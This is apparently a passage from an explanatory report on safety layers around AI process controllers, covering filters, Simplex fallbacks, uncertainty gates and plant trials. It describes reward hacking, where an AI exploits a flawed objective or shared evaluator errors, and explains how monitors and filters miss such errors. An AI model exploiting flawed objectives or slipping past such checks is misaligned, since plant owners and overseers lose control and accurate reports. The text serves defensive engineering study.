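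Which correction counts as the smallest also depends on the units. If the AI sets both a temperature and a pump speed in a plant, engineers have to decide how many degrees are equivalent to a one per cent change in speed. The formula ranks actions only by their distance from the AI's proposal, so it doesn't account for coolant use or catalyst wear.

### When cooling takes two minutes to act

Now suppose that a change in the valve opening takes two minutes to affect the temperature. The reactor is at 84°C and the valve has been shut for some time. In the worst case, the next readings are 87.5°C, 91°C and 94.5°C. At 84°C, 87.5°C and 91°C, the formula predicts less than 95°C a minute later, so the AI is allowed to keep the valve shut. At 94.5°C the filter imposes an opening of 50%, but this has no effect for two minutes. The temperature passes 98°C, and the reactor trips before it reaches 101.5°C.

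*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explains that the filter errs by checking the action against the current state, because the action will take effect in a later one. The filter should instead predict the state at the end of the delay and check the action against that. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) points out that the decision then depends on past actions as well as measurements, because the earlier actions have not yet taken effect.

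A single temperature therefore no longer describes the reactor's recoverable set. The table assumes a fallback controller that orders full cooling immediately.

| Valve opening over the past two minutes | Highest temperature from which the fallback can avoid the trip |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93.0°C |
| 20% | 95.4°C |
| 40% | 97.8°C |
| 50% | 99.0°C |

If the valve starts shut, the temperature can rise by 2 × 3.5 = 7°C before the cooling takes effect. The fallback controller therefore has to start at 93°C or below, and starting at exactly 93°C leaves no margin. The 95°C limit is too high for this case, since the temperature could reach 102°C after a hand-back at 95°C. With the valve at 40%, where the AI normally holds it, the same limit leaves a margin of almost 3°C.

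### Predictive filters

A predictive filter looks for a complete safe continuation of the proposed action. In Schoellig and colleagues' version, it plans N steps ahead by solving

minimise ‖u₀ − u_AI‖² over u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 at every step, with x_N in S₀

The plan starts from the current state x₀, the function g expresses the limits, and S₀ is again a set in which a simple controller can hold the plant. The filter sends only the first action, u₀, to the plant and computes the others to check that a safe path exists. If such a plan can start with the AI's action, the filter passes that action unchanged. The filter plans again at the next step.

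Suppose the delayed reactor is at 84°C with the valve shut, and the filter plans for full cooling from the next minute onwards. The filter lets the AI keep the valve shut at 84°C and 87.5°C, because the temperature would then peak at no more than 98°C. At 91°C, another minute with the valve shut could bring the peak to 91 + 3 × 3.5 = 101.5°C, so the filter raises the opening to 25%, which keeps the peak to 100°C. In practice, engineers would add a margin. The predictive filter intervenes earlier than the one-step filter, which did not intervene until 94.5°C despite its seemingly stricter limit of 95°C.

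In an early version, *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), if the software cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which still leads to the safe set.

Model predictive shielding is a variant that needs less computation because it does no optimisation. It simulates one step of the AI's action followed by the fallback controller. If the simulated plant stays within the limits and reaches S₀, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the fallback controller acts immediately.

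Kim and colleagues show that this rule can cause needless interventions, because it depends on whether the fallback would be safe after one step, not on whether the AI's own course is safe. In one of their simulations, a robot had to cross a narrow hallway that a faster obstacle swept repeatedly, with a side pocket as the only refuge. Model predictive shielding left the main controller in charge for 55.3% of the steps, and a barrier-function filter did so for 28.8%. Both kept the robot safe, but it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. A third method, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the main controller can continue before the fallback has to take over. It left the main controller in charge for 87.5% of the steps, and the robot reached the goal.

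These figures come from five simulated trials of a task that suits gatekeeper, which one of the paper's authors helped to develop. However, the problem also appeared when Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, ran 10,000 scenarios with several protective measures around a learned controller for a simulated robot arm. Its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* reports that each measure made the arm safer, but the measures also stopped it in some scenarios that it would have completed safely. An overly cautious filter can reduce safety if operators respond by switching it off. The designers of the automatic system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes this order as critical to the system's acceptance.

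Computing time is less of an obstacle in a process plant than in a robot. The slowest filter in Kim and colleagues' tests needed 28 milliseconds per decision, while the reactor's AI acts only once a minute. A filter using a detailed plant model would take longer.

### The Simplex architecture

Fallback controllers usually follow a design called the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. In the reactor, these are the AI, the PID loop and the switching logic. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the design was first meant to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running.

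Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting example. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, while a slow one has been proved correct. A user can run the fast program, check that the items are all there and in order, and use the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. In a plant, there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one, so the monitor checks the state that the command would lead to. It rejects any command that might make the plant unstable and accepts all others. A Simplex monitor can therefore check a neural network's commands without information about how the network works, but it also accepts many commands that are poor but would not destabilize the plant.

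Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The design works only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, those two run on time, and the simple controller works correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for. If the reactor's AI and PID loop shared a computer, an AI program that used up all the memory could stop both.

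The monitor also has to switch early enough. Phan and colleagues list three ways to decide when. The monitor can simulate the proposed action for one step, calculate every state the plant could reach in one step, or shrink the recoverable set by the largest possible change in one step and switch when the plant leaves the smaller set. In the delayed reactor, the temperature can rise by 3.5°C between two checks, so the third method sets the threshold for a shut valve at 93 − 3.5 = 89.5°C. This method is simple to verify but crude. If engineers applied 89.5°C to every valve position, the AI could not run the reactor at 92°C with the valve 40% open, although the fallback controller could easily recover it from there.

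### Transferring control

Switching from one controller to the other can disturb the plant. Suppose the AI holds the reactor at 92°C while the standby PID loop has a setpoint of 80°C. A PID loop adds up past errors, so after an hour of this 12°C error its output would be stuck at full cooling. When the PID loop took over, the valve would jump from 40% to 100%, and the reactor might cool so far that the reaction died down. Engineers usually prevent this by making the standby loop track the actual valve position, so that it starts from 40%, and then lowering its setpoint gradually from 92°C to 80°C.

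*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two outputs as another remedy. The classical design gives the AI a weight of 1 and the fallback a weight of 0, then swaps these weights when it switches to the fallback. With intermediate weights, control can pass gradually from one to the other.

In an emergency, however, a smooth transfer uses up time. The 93°C figure is correct only if the fallback controller orders full cooling immediately. If it orders half cooling for the first minute, the temperature can rise by another 0.5°C, and the fallback has to start at 92.5°C or below. If the filter's rate limit of 10 percentage points a minute also applies to the fallback, the temperature can rise by 15.5°C in all, and the fallback has to start at 84.5°C. Engineers therefore need two kinds of hand-back, a smooth one for a lost connection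 or an operator's request, and an abrupt one for a reactor near the edge of the recoverable set.

### Returning control to the AI

In the traditional Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe, but one brief disturbance would end the AI's operation. Returning control to the AI as soon as its action passes the check again can cause rapid switching between the two controllers.

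Suppose the cooling acts at once, there are no disturbances, and the AI keeps proposing an opening of 20%. The monitor accepts this up to 92.7°C. Above that, a 20% opening could let the temperature exceed 95°C, so the fallback opens the valve fully. If the temperature starts at 92°C, the next eight readings, taken a minute apart, are 93.8, 90.8, 92.6, 94.4, 91.4, 93.2, 90.2 and 92°C, and then the cycle repeats. In these eight minutes, the valve jumps between 20% and 100% six times, which is more than 1,000 jumps a day.

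Such jumps wear out the valve and can also make the filter less reliable. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) explains that a filter's guarantee depends on an estimate of how wrong its plant model can be. If engineers made that estimate from slow, ordinary changes, rapid changes near a limit can produce larger errors and cause the plant to exceed the limit. The paper proposes a longer prediction horizon so that the filter starts correcting earlier.

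It also helps to let the AI resume only below 85°C, a stricter condition that reduces the valve's jumps in eight minutes from six to two. The reactor still swings between about 85°C and 94°C because the AI keeps proposing the same opening. One of Phan and colleagues' two rules for returning control would prevent this. The monitor first simulates the plant under the AI for a set period, and it leaves the fallback in charge if another switch would follow. A ten-minute simulation would be enough for the reactor, since the AI would trigger another switch after five minutes. The other rule is to wait until the plant is a certain distance from the switching boundary. In their experiments, the exact period or distance made little difference. They also retrain the AI while the fallback runs the plant.

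*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls a system "latched" if it stays with the fallback until a separate release condition holds. That condition can be a fixed time, a particular state of the plant or an operator's decision. For the reactor, an operator's approval is the better choice whenever control went back to the fallback for an unknown reason. The plant has run on its old controller for years, so waiting some hours before the AI resumes control does little harm.

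### When the model of the plant is wrong

Except for clamps and rate limits, all these methods rely on a forecast. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make a predictive filter fail. If deposits reduce full cooling from 6°C to 5°C a minute in the reactor without a delay, the filter still imposes an opening of 0.42 at 94°C, but the temperature can now reach 95.4°C. An error in the delay is worse. If the cooling takes three minutes to act instead of two, a fallback that starts from a shut valve at 93°C can let the temperature reach 103.5°C.

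Filters can allow for errors by keeping a margin. In the 2018 predictive filter, the margin widens over the course of the plan as uncertainty accumulates. If nothing corrected an error of 0.5°C a minute, the margin would be 1°C after two minutes and 15°C after half an hour. A longer plan therefore makes the filter more dependent on its model, although it reduces rapid switching.

Shields have the same weakness in a less visible form. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the controller wins whenever the plant behaves in a way that the model rules out. Without this rule, the calculation could not produce a guarantee. But if the inflow to the tank reached 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even though the proof would still be valid.

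The reactor's owners can detect some of these errors. If a reading is higher than the worst case the filter predicted a minute earlier, the model, the thermometer or the assumed disturbance is wrong. This is a good reason to hand back control immediately, even if the reactor is still below 95°C.

### A fallback controller outside its experience

Even an old controller with a long record is a proven fallback only in the states where it has worked. Engineers tuned the reactor's PID loop at 80°C. At 92°C the reaction is faster and the same valve movement may have a different effect, so the loop might respond too weakly or start to oscillate. An AI that finds new and more profitable operating points is therefore likely to leave the region where its fallback is known to work.

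Kim and colleagues note that a poor fallback shrinks the set of recoverable states, so a filter that accounts for this has to intervene more often. It is more dangerous for the filter to assume full cooling when the real fallback is a cautious PID loop, because it would then accept states from which that loop could not recover. One remedy, suggested by the Boeing 777 rule, is to let the AI operate only where engineers have shown that the fallback works. For the reactor, engineers would practise hand-backs from 85°C, then 88°C and so on, raising the operating limit only after each one succeeds.

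### No safe action left

Sometimes every available action fails the test. Without a delay, full cooling lowers the temperature by at least 2.5°C a minute, so above 97.5°C no valve position can guarantee 95°C a minute later. A correct filter would never let the reactor get that hot, but a disturbance larger than 0.5°C might push it there, or an operator might switch the AI on when the reactor is already too hot. The optimisation then has no solution. Unless its designers have decided what should happen next, the program might repeat the last valve position or let the AI's proposal through.

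Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least risky actions. Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints, which allow a violation ε but penalise it. For the reactor, the filter would minimise (u − u_AI)² + λε and keep the temperature at or below 95 + ε. The penalty λ has to be large enough to keep the violation small. If the AI proposes a 20% opening at 98.5°C, a penalty of 0.1 gives an opening of only 50%, and the temperature could reach 99°C. A penalty of 1 gives full cooling and at most 96°C.

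Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, and this solution steers the plant back towards states in which the original filter works. They demonstrate the method only in numerical examples. No such method can add cooling capacity to the plant. If the delayed reactor is at 98°C with the valve shut, every valve position leads to a trip, so the interlock is the only remaining protection.

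### Filters that learn

Building an accurate model takes a lot of work, so some researchers train the filter instead. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the predictive filter's optimisation problem. Engineers normally derive its constraints from a model of the plant, but here the constraints are adjustable numbers that reinforcement learning tunes by trial and error. The reward penalises broken limits and large corrections, and it gives a bonus for leaving the proposed action almost unchanged. In simulations, the learned filter kept systems within their limits more reliably than a conventional predictive filter or an ordinary neural network, with smaller corrections and less computation.

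Its structure also makes it much easier to prove safe than an ordinary neural network. After training, a further calculation searches for the combination of safe state and proposed action for which the filter's output would take the plant furthest out of the safe set. If this largest violation is zero or less, the filter keeps the plant safe from every starting point in the set, whatever the controller proposes.

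Training is model-free, but the guarantee requires a model of the plant because the worst-case calculation contains the plant's equations. These equations must be linear and have no disturbance term, whereas a reactor's heat production typically rises faster than linearly with temperature. The proof also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem exactly. In training, the software stops after a fixed number of iterations, such as ten, and an operator who kept this limit for speed would be running a different filter from the one in the proof. Finally, the worst-case search is nonconvex, so a solver can return a case that is not the worst. A certificate for the reactor would need a solver that can rule this out.

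## When should an action be rejected because the model is uncertain?

An uncertainty gate estimates the reliability of each forecast separately. A filter with a fixed safety margin uses the same margin for every forecast. That margin has to be large enough for the least reliable forecasts, so it also restricts the AI where the model has data from thousands of similar cases.

### Missing data and noise

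A forecast can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar cases. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. More data of the same kind will not remove aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, which arises when the plant varies in ways that the model's inputs cannot predict, such as small changes in the raw material.

Random variation and missing knowledge call for different responses. If the reactor's temperature fluctuates by 2°C around a well-known average, engineers need a wider margin but have no reason to distrust the AI. If the raw material comes from a new supplier, even the average is in doubt, and the fallback controller may be the better choice until there is more data.

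*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty in a controller for electricity networks. Several neural networks each predict a distribution of outcomes. The average variance within these distributions measures uncertainty from noise, and the distance between them measures uncertainty from missing data. Suppose three networks forecast average temperatures of 90°C, 92°C and 94°C for the reactor, each with a standard deviation of 1°C. The noise variance is 1, and the variance between the averages is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.7. With far more data, the averages might move close to 92°C, but each network would still predict a standard deviation of 1°C.

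### What disagreement in an ensemble measures

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. The ten networks that Luo and colleagues used at the chiller plants had the same structure and training records, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the records. Their forecasts converge where records are plentiful, because all ten have to fit the same values, but spread out where there are no records, because each network extrapolates differently. The spread σ therefore tends to grow as the AI moves away from how the plant has run before.

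This spread leaves out noise, because each network predicts a single number. For a reading with an upper limit, that number is the expected peak over the next 15 minutes. If all ten networks forecast a peak of 94.9°C for the reactor, σ would be zero and the action would pass a 95°C limit, even though noise would push many of the actual peaks above 95°C.

### Two actions with the same average forecast

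The chiller-plant rule kept an action only if μ + ασ ≤ u, with α = 1. For the reactor, the limit u is 95°C. Suppose its AI proposes a valve opening of 38% on two days, once with the usual raw material and once with material from a new supplier.

| Raw material | Forecasts of the ten networks (°C) | μ | σ | μ + σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 92.0, 92.4, 92.6, 92.8, 93.0, 93.0, 93.2, 93.4, 93.6, 94.0 | 93.0 | 0.6 | 93.6 | Passes |
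| New | 89, 90, 91, 92, 93, 93, 94, 95, 96, 97 | 93.0 | 2.4 | 95.4 | Rejected |

The average forecast is 93°C in both cases, so a gate that used only μ would pass both actions. With α = 4, the rule would reject the first action too, at 95.2°C.

If the forecast errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the true value would exceed μ + σ about 16% of the time and μ + 2σ about 2% of the time. An ensemble's spread may not match its real errors, so α doesn't correspond to a fixed probability and has to be tuned. A value of 1 suited the chiller plants, where small violations of the limits on readings were acceptable, but a reactor close to its trip temperature would need a higher value.

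Other gates reject any action whose forecast has a spread above a fixed threshold, however far the forecast is from a limit. If the forecast is 82°C with a σ of 5°C, the chiller-plant rule passes the action, because the forecast plus one σ is 87°C, well below the 95°C limit. A gate with a σ threshold of 2°C rejects it. The stricter gate makes sense if a poorly understood action could have effects that the monitored readings would not show.

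### Looking for uncertainty on purpose

The chiller software normally penalized uncertain actions, but in about 5% of its decisions it favored them in order to explore. Suppose one action has a predicted energy use of 100 with a spread of 2, and another has 103 with a spread of 8. In normal operation, the software added the spread to the prediction, which favored the first action (102 against 111). In an exploratory step, it subtracted the spread, which made the second action more likely to be chosen (95 against 98).

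The rule for temperatures and other readings with limits applied before this choice, so the experiments were confined to actions that seemed safe but whose energy use was uncertain. Zhang's controller also uses one uncertainty score in both ways. During training, the score is a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, while in operation a high score makes the controller hand back control.

### Risk, uncertainty or both

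A gate should check both predicted risk and uncertainty. If it checks only uncertainty, it can allow an action that the model predicts will be dangerous. For example, if all ten networks forecast 97°C for a 30% opening, they agree perfectly, but the action is still unacceptable. Checking only predicted risk is also insufficient, because a model can predict low risk in a region where it has no data.

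In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) compared the options on two simulated tasks and on a robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector. A single neural network estimated both the risk of a future safety violation and how much evidence supported that estimate. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeded its threshold, a recovery controller trained on human demonstrations took over.

The combined gate had 23.5% fewer unsafe events than a gate based on risk alone, and 31.1% fewer than one based on uncertainty alone. Compared with the risk-only gate, the reduction varied a great deal by task:

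| Task | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, risk and uncertainty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 234 | 154 | 34% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 360 | 310 | 14% |
| Plugging in a USB connector (real robot) | 32 | 15 | 53% |

The final success rate on the USB task also rose, from 66% to 83%, so the extra caution did not reduce performance. The real-robot result comes from only three three-hour training sessions per method, but it is still good evidence for using both signals. The chiller-plant rule also uses both, more simply, by adding σ to the forecast.

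The gate was much less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where it matters most. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the network detected 57% of unsafe USB attempts, down from 82%. An ensemble detected only 43%. Shithil and Liu give no formal guarantee against violations.

### Where to set the threshold

The threshold should be low enough to catch most dangerous cases without handing control back too often. Zhang's procedure uses a simulator to find situations in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference controller, and records the learned controller's uncertainty score in each. It then sets the threshold so that the gate misses only a chosen share of these situations. If engineers found 20 such situations for the reactor and accepted missing 10%, they would put the threshold just above the second-lowest of the 20 scores.

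Zhang tested the method on a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points, where the AI controlled 286 quantities. When uncertainty exceeded the threshold, a conventional optimiser took over, using a simplified model of the network.

| Share of bad cases the gate may miss | Test episodes with a hand-over | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

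The excess constraint cost is the penalty for breaking voltage and load limits, minus the penalty the reference controller would incur. These results look less impressive when compared with chance. If the optimiser always did as well as the reference, handing over 76% of episodes at random would remove roughly 76% of the excess, compared with 94% when using the uncertainty score. The looser setting improved more on chance, removing 88% of the excess against roughly 62%. The score does pick out harmful cases, but the stricter gate needed the optimiser in three out of four episodes.

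Conventional novelty detectors recognised unusual conditions almost as well as the ensemble did, but their scores had little or no relation to how badly the controller then performed. The ensemble's score correlated moderately with the harm, at 0.61 for lost reward and 0.46 for constraint costs. This correlation is more useful for a gate than recognising unusual conditions, since many of them are harmless.

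The procedure needs a simulator and a good reference controller, which many plants lack. Zhang also had to calibrate each trained model separately, because the raw scores of different ensembles were not comparable. The chiller-plant networks were retrained every day, so a threshold of this kind would have needed daily recalibration.

### Approving a controller before it runs

Engineers can also apply the idea once to a whole controller, before it takes charge of the plant. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, test a trained controller in simulation, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. From the results, a neural network predicts a risk score p for the controller. The method then adds a margin q, based on how far the network underestimated the risk of 500 other controllers. With a limit of 0.05, there are three possible decisions:

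| Decision | Condition | Example with q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | p + q ≤ 0.05 | p = 0.02 |
| Abstain and use a conventional controller | p ≤ 0.05 < p + q | p = 0.04 |
| Refuse | p > 0.05 | p = 0.08 |

Abstaining means the evidence is too weak to decide, though more testing might settle the question. Refusing means the controller looks unsafe, so a better one is needed.

In simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4% of the controllers approved by the new method were unsafe, compared with 8.6% of those approved by an ensemble-based gate. The new method also reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases, compared with 79.8% for the ensemble gate. Its formal guarantee is weaker than these results, since it only limits the chance of approving an unsafe controller to 10%.

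Even that guarantee holds only for the operating conditions engineers specify in advance. When conditions differed from those by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the share in the 30% case to 9.2%. Thresholds set on past conditions therefore become much less reliable when the plant changes, which is also when a learned controller is most likely to fail. Daily retraining adds another problem, because each day's version is technically a new controller that nobody has approved.

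### Networks that are wrong together

Disagreement among the networks reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose all the training records date from when the reactor's cooling pipes were clean. After deposits build up, the ten networks might still forecast 93°C with a spread of 0.6°C, and the gate would pass the action even though the reactor was heading for 97°C.

The early chiller-plant networks are a real example of a shared error, because their forecasts often did not depend on the proposed action. If this is true of all ten networks, σ is the same for every action, and the gate cannot distinguish a setting that the plant has used for years from one it has never tried. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the networks' responses with several dozen relationships that they knew from engineering and past data.

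Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. They study groups of language models that score answers, but the same algebra applies to forecasts. Write the error of network j as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J networks and uⱼ is particular to one. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the average forecast's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

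The common error c does not appear in the second line. If c has a standard deviation of 3°C and u one of 1°C, the predictions of ten networks typically have a spread of about 1°C, while their average is off by about 3°C. Adding networks reduces only the second term of the first line, so the 3°C error would remain even with a thousand networks.

Searching through many actions makes such errors worse, since an action can score highest just because the model overestimates it. Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors with roughly bell-shaped tails, the highest score among K options overstates that option's true value by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations on average. This bound is 2.1 standard deviations for ten options and 4.8 for the 100,000 candidate actions at the chiller plants. The standard deviation is that of the error in the ensemble's average prediction, including the error its members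 share.

They also prove that the models' own scores cannot reveal a shared error without further assumptions or an outside reference. A plant has such a reference for temperatures, because a thermometer shows within minutes of each action whether the forecast was right. The error from the deposits would therefore soon become visible if the thermometer was accurate.

### Rejected actions leave no data

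A gate can also keep the model uncertain. If it rejects the 38% opening because the new raw material is unfamiliar, the plant never records what that opening does, and the networks' predictions are just as uncertain the next day. The fallback controller does not help much, because it keeps the reactor near 80°C and adds records only near that temperature.

The chiller plants show how valuable the missing data can be. The model did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, even after the engineers redesigned the networks' inputs. They solved this by training only on data from the AI's own exploration. The rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data, but it had hardly varied its actions.

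For the reactor, the solution is to run planned experiments that the gate would normally reject. With the new raw material, engineers could lower the valve from 60% to 55%, wait for the temperature to settle, retrain the networks and then try 50%. Each step stays close to existing data and well inside the recoverable set. Letting the AI choose such experiments near the 95°C limit would be riskier, because an unexpected result there could cause a trip.

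### Is the gate an independent layer?

A gate that relies on the AI's own model does not count as independent, because it uses the same training records, sensors and software as the forecasts it checks. In a layer of protection analysis, it should therefore get no credit for protecting against an accident that begins with a wrong forecast. It is still a useful feature of the controller because it can reduce the number of demands on the interlock.

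These uncertainty checks differ in how independent they are of the controller. In Zhang's design, the networks that supply the uncertainty score also trained the controller, so a mistake in them can both cause a bad action and keep the uncertainty score from flagging it. Shithil and Liu's safety network is more independent because it learned from labelled failures rather than the task's reward, but it uses the same cameras as the controller.

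Training models separately only partly prevents them from sharing errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) studied ensembles of the models that score a language model's answers during training. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed since the earliest stage of training than when they differed only in the final stage, but even the more varied ensembles had shared errors that the language model could exploit. A second ensemble would therefore add less protection for the reactor than a simple heat-balance calculation with its own thermometer, which is likely to fail in different ways.

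### A flawed objective in familiar conditions

All these gates measure uncertainty about an action's outcome. When the reactor's AI holds the valve at 40%, it correctly forecasts 92°C with no uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated and fully independent gate would therefore allow this action, although the action costs the owners money.

The gate also becomes less likely to reject 92°C over time. In the first days at that temperature, the networks' forecasts might range from 91°C to 93°C. After a month they have tens of thousands of records from it, and the forecasts almost coincide. If the networks learn only from the AI's own operation, as at the chiller plants, they may end up with less data from the reactor's old operating point of 80°C than from 92°C. A gate with a fixed threshold could then reject a return to 80°C while allowing the wasteful 92°C.

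Approval before operation has the same gap. Jang and colleagues score a controller on how often it breaks limits, how bad the worst cases are and how quickly the plant recovers. A controller that steadily holds the reactor at 92°C would do well on all three. Zhang's score covers the AI's long-term reward and its constraint costs, but it uses the reward as written. More experience reduces the networks' uncertainty about how much reward an action will earn, but doesn't affect whether that reward is the right one.

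### Doubt about the reward itself

One proposed remedy is to make the AI uncertain about its objective too. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, replaces the estimated value μ of an action with

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here σₘ is the disagreement among the AI's own value estimates and σₕ is the disagreement among people who rate the action. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. An action with a high but disputed value can therefore rank below one with a lower, undisputed value.

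Suppose the reactor's production manager and energy manager rate each valve opening only by product and coolant, while the maintenance engineer also subtracts catalyst wear. The AI's own estimates agree, so σₘ is zero, and λβ is set to 0.02.

| Valve opening | AI's score | Three ratings | σₕ | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88 | 88, 88, 68 | 11.5 | 71.5 |
| 50% | 95 | 95, 95, 65 | 17.3 | 70.6 |
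| 40% | 102 | 102, 102, 56 | 26.6 | 66.6 |

The AI now chooses 60%, which is the best opening for the owners. With half the penalty it would choose 50%. But the method works here only because one rater, the maintenance engineer, knows about the catalyst wear. If the engineer had also overlooked it, the ratings would agree, σₕ would be zero, and the AI would go back to 40%. Since the engineer does know, the owners could instead ask the engineer and add wear to the objective.

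Singha explicitly assumes that the possible error in the reward grows with the uncertainty, and the experiments build this assumption in. In small grid worlds, an agent could collect 4 points by entering a trap or 10 by reaching the goal. Three simulated raters provided σₕ. One of them gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so the raters' disagreement marked the squares that the agent was supposed to avoid.

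On the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits over 100 episodes from 4,290 with a standard learning method to 274, a 93.6% reduction. However, the reported rewards suggest that the agent never reached the goal, and neither did the agents trained with the other four methods compared. For all five, the average reward matches a 100-step episode with a 4-point penalty for each trap visit, a 0.1-point penalty for every other step, and none of the 10 points for reaching the goal.

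A comparison of variants on the smallest grid is more informative about how the method works:

| Variant | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimates | 16.2 |
| Both estimates, but no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for disagreement among raters only | 9 |
| Discount for disagreement among value estimates only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

Measuring uncertainty made little difference until the measurements affected the choice of action. The benefit of adding real raters is harder to estimate, because their disagreements may not occur where the objective is flawed.

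Research on language models helps show the limits of using reward uncertainty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that training on a growing ensemble of reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, provided the models' errors are unbiased. An error that the models share persists as the ensemble grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment where several models judged answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the judges' scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

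A missing term in the objective is a shared error of this kind, because every model trained on that objective lacks the term. Detecting the error requires a measurement that isn't part of the objective. The reactor's temperature can be measured with a thermometer within minutes, but the owners may have to wait until the next inspection to measure catalyst wear.

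## What have live plant trials with these layers shown?

Most results so far come from simulations, where a failed safety layer causes no physical damage, and trials on working plants are much rarer. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods, mainly from their abstracts. Researchers had tested the method only in simulation in 18 of the studies, and on physical hardware or at a production site in just 5. Jang and colleagues attribute the shortage of live process controllers to the lack of a way to certify them.

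Published trials show that AI controllers with protections around them can run real equipment for weeks or years, but provide much less evidence about how much of the plant's safety came from the AI and how much from the protections.

### Two cooling trials with many layers

In 2016, Google's data centres began using an AI that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and entered by hand. The operators found this too much work, and by 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence, and the local control system checks the chosen action again. The software continuously monitors the safety constraints, and the cloud and the site communicate constantly. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically moves to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to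 avoid sudden changes. The site's old rules serve as the fallback controller, and the operators can override the AI at any time.

Google also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Even so, the energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growth in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But a comparison with the past can't separate the AI's effect from changes in weather, equipment or working practices. Researchers had already criticised Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

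Luo and colleagues used a similar algorithm but a much better comparison. They tested it at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the old rule-based controller alternated daily. The team discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane, which supplied the building management system, had tuned the old controller beforehand, so it was a stronger baseline than the AI would have faced in an average building.

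AI control cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. It saved more when the weather was cool and the load was low, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves the controller fewer choices. Both trials took place between seasons, so the savings over a hot summer might be smaller.

Besides the AI's 59 constraints on actions and 24 on readings, and the building management system's own checks, both sites had a fallback controller. By default this old controller was in charge, and the plant accepted the AI's actions only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the old controller in any of these cases:

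- The AI violated a constraint by more than the tolerable amount.
- The AI produced no action, because of a software bug or conflicting constraints.
- The AI's developers or Trane switched it off because they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

After a manual switch-off, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

The first condition allowed small violations. Luo and colleagues report that the AI satisfied the constraints on readings most of the time, about as often as the old controller, which sometimes violated them partly because some were too tight.

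### A data centre with few external protections

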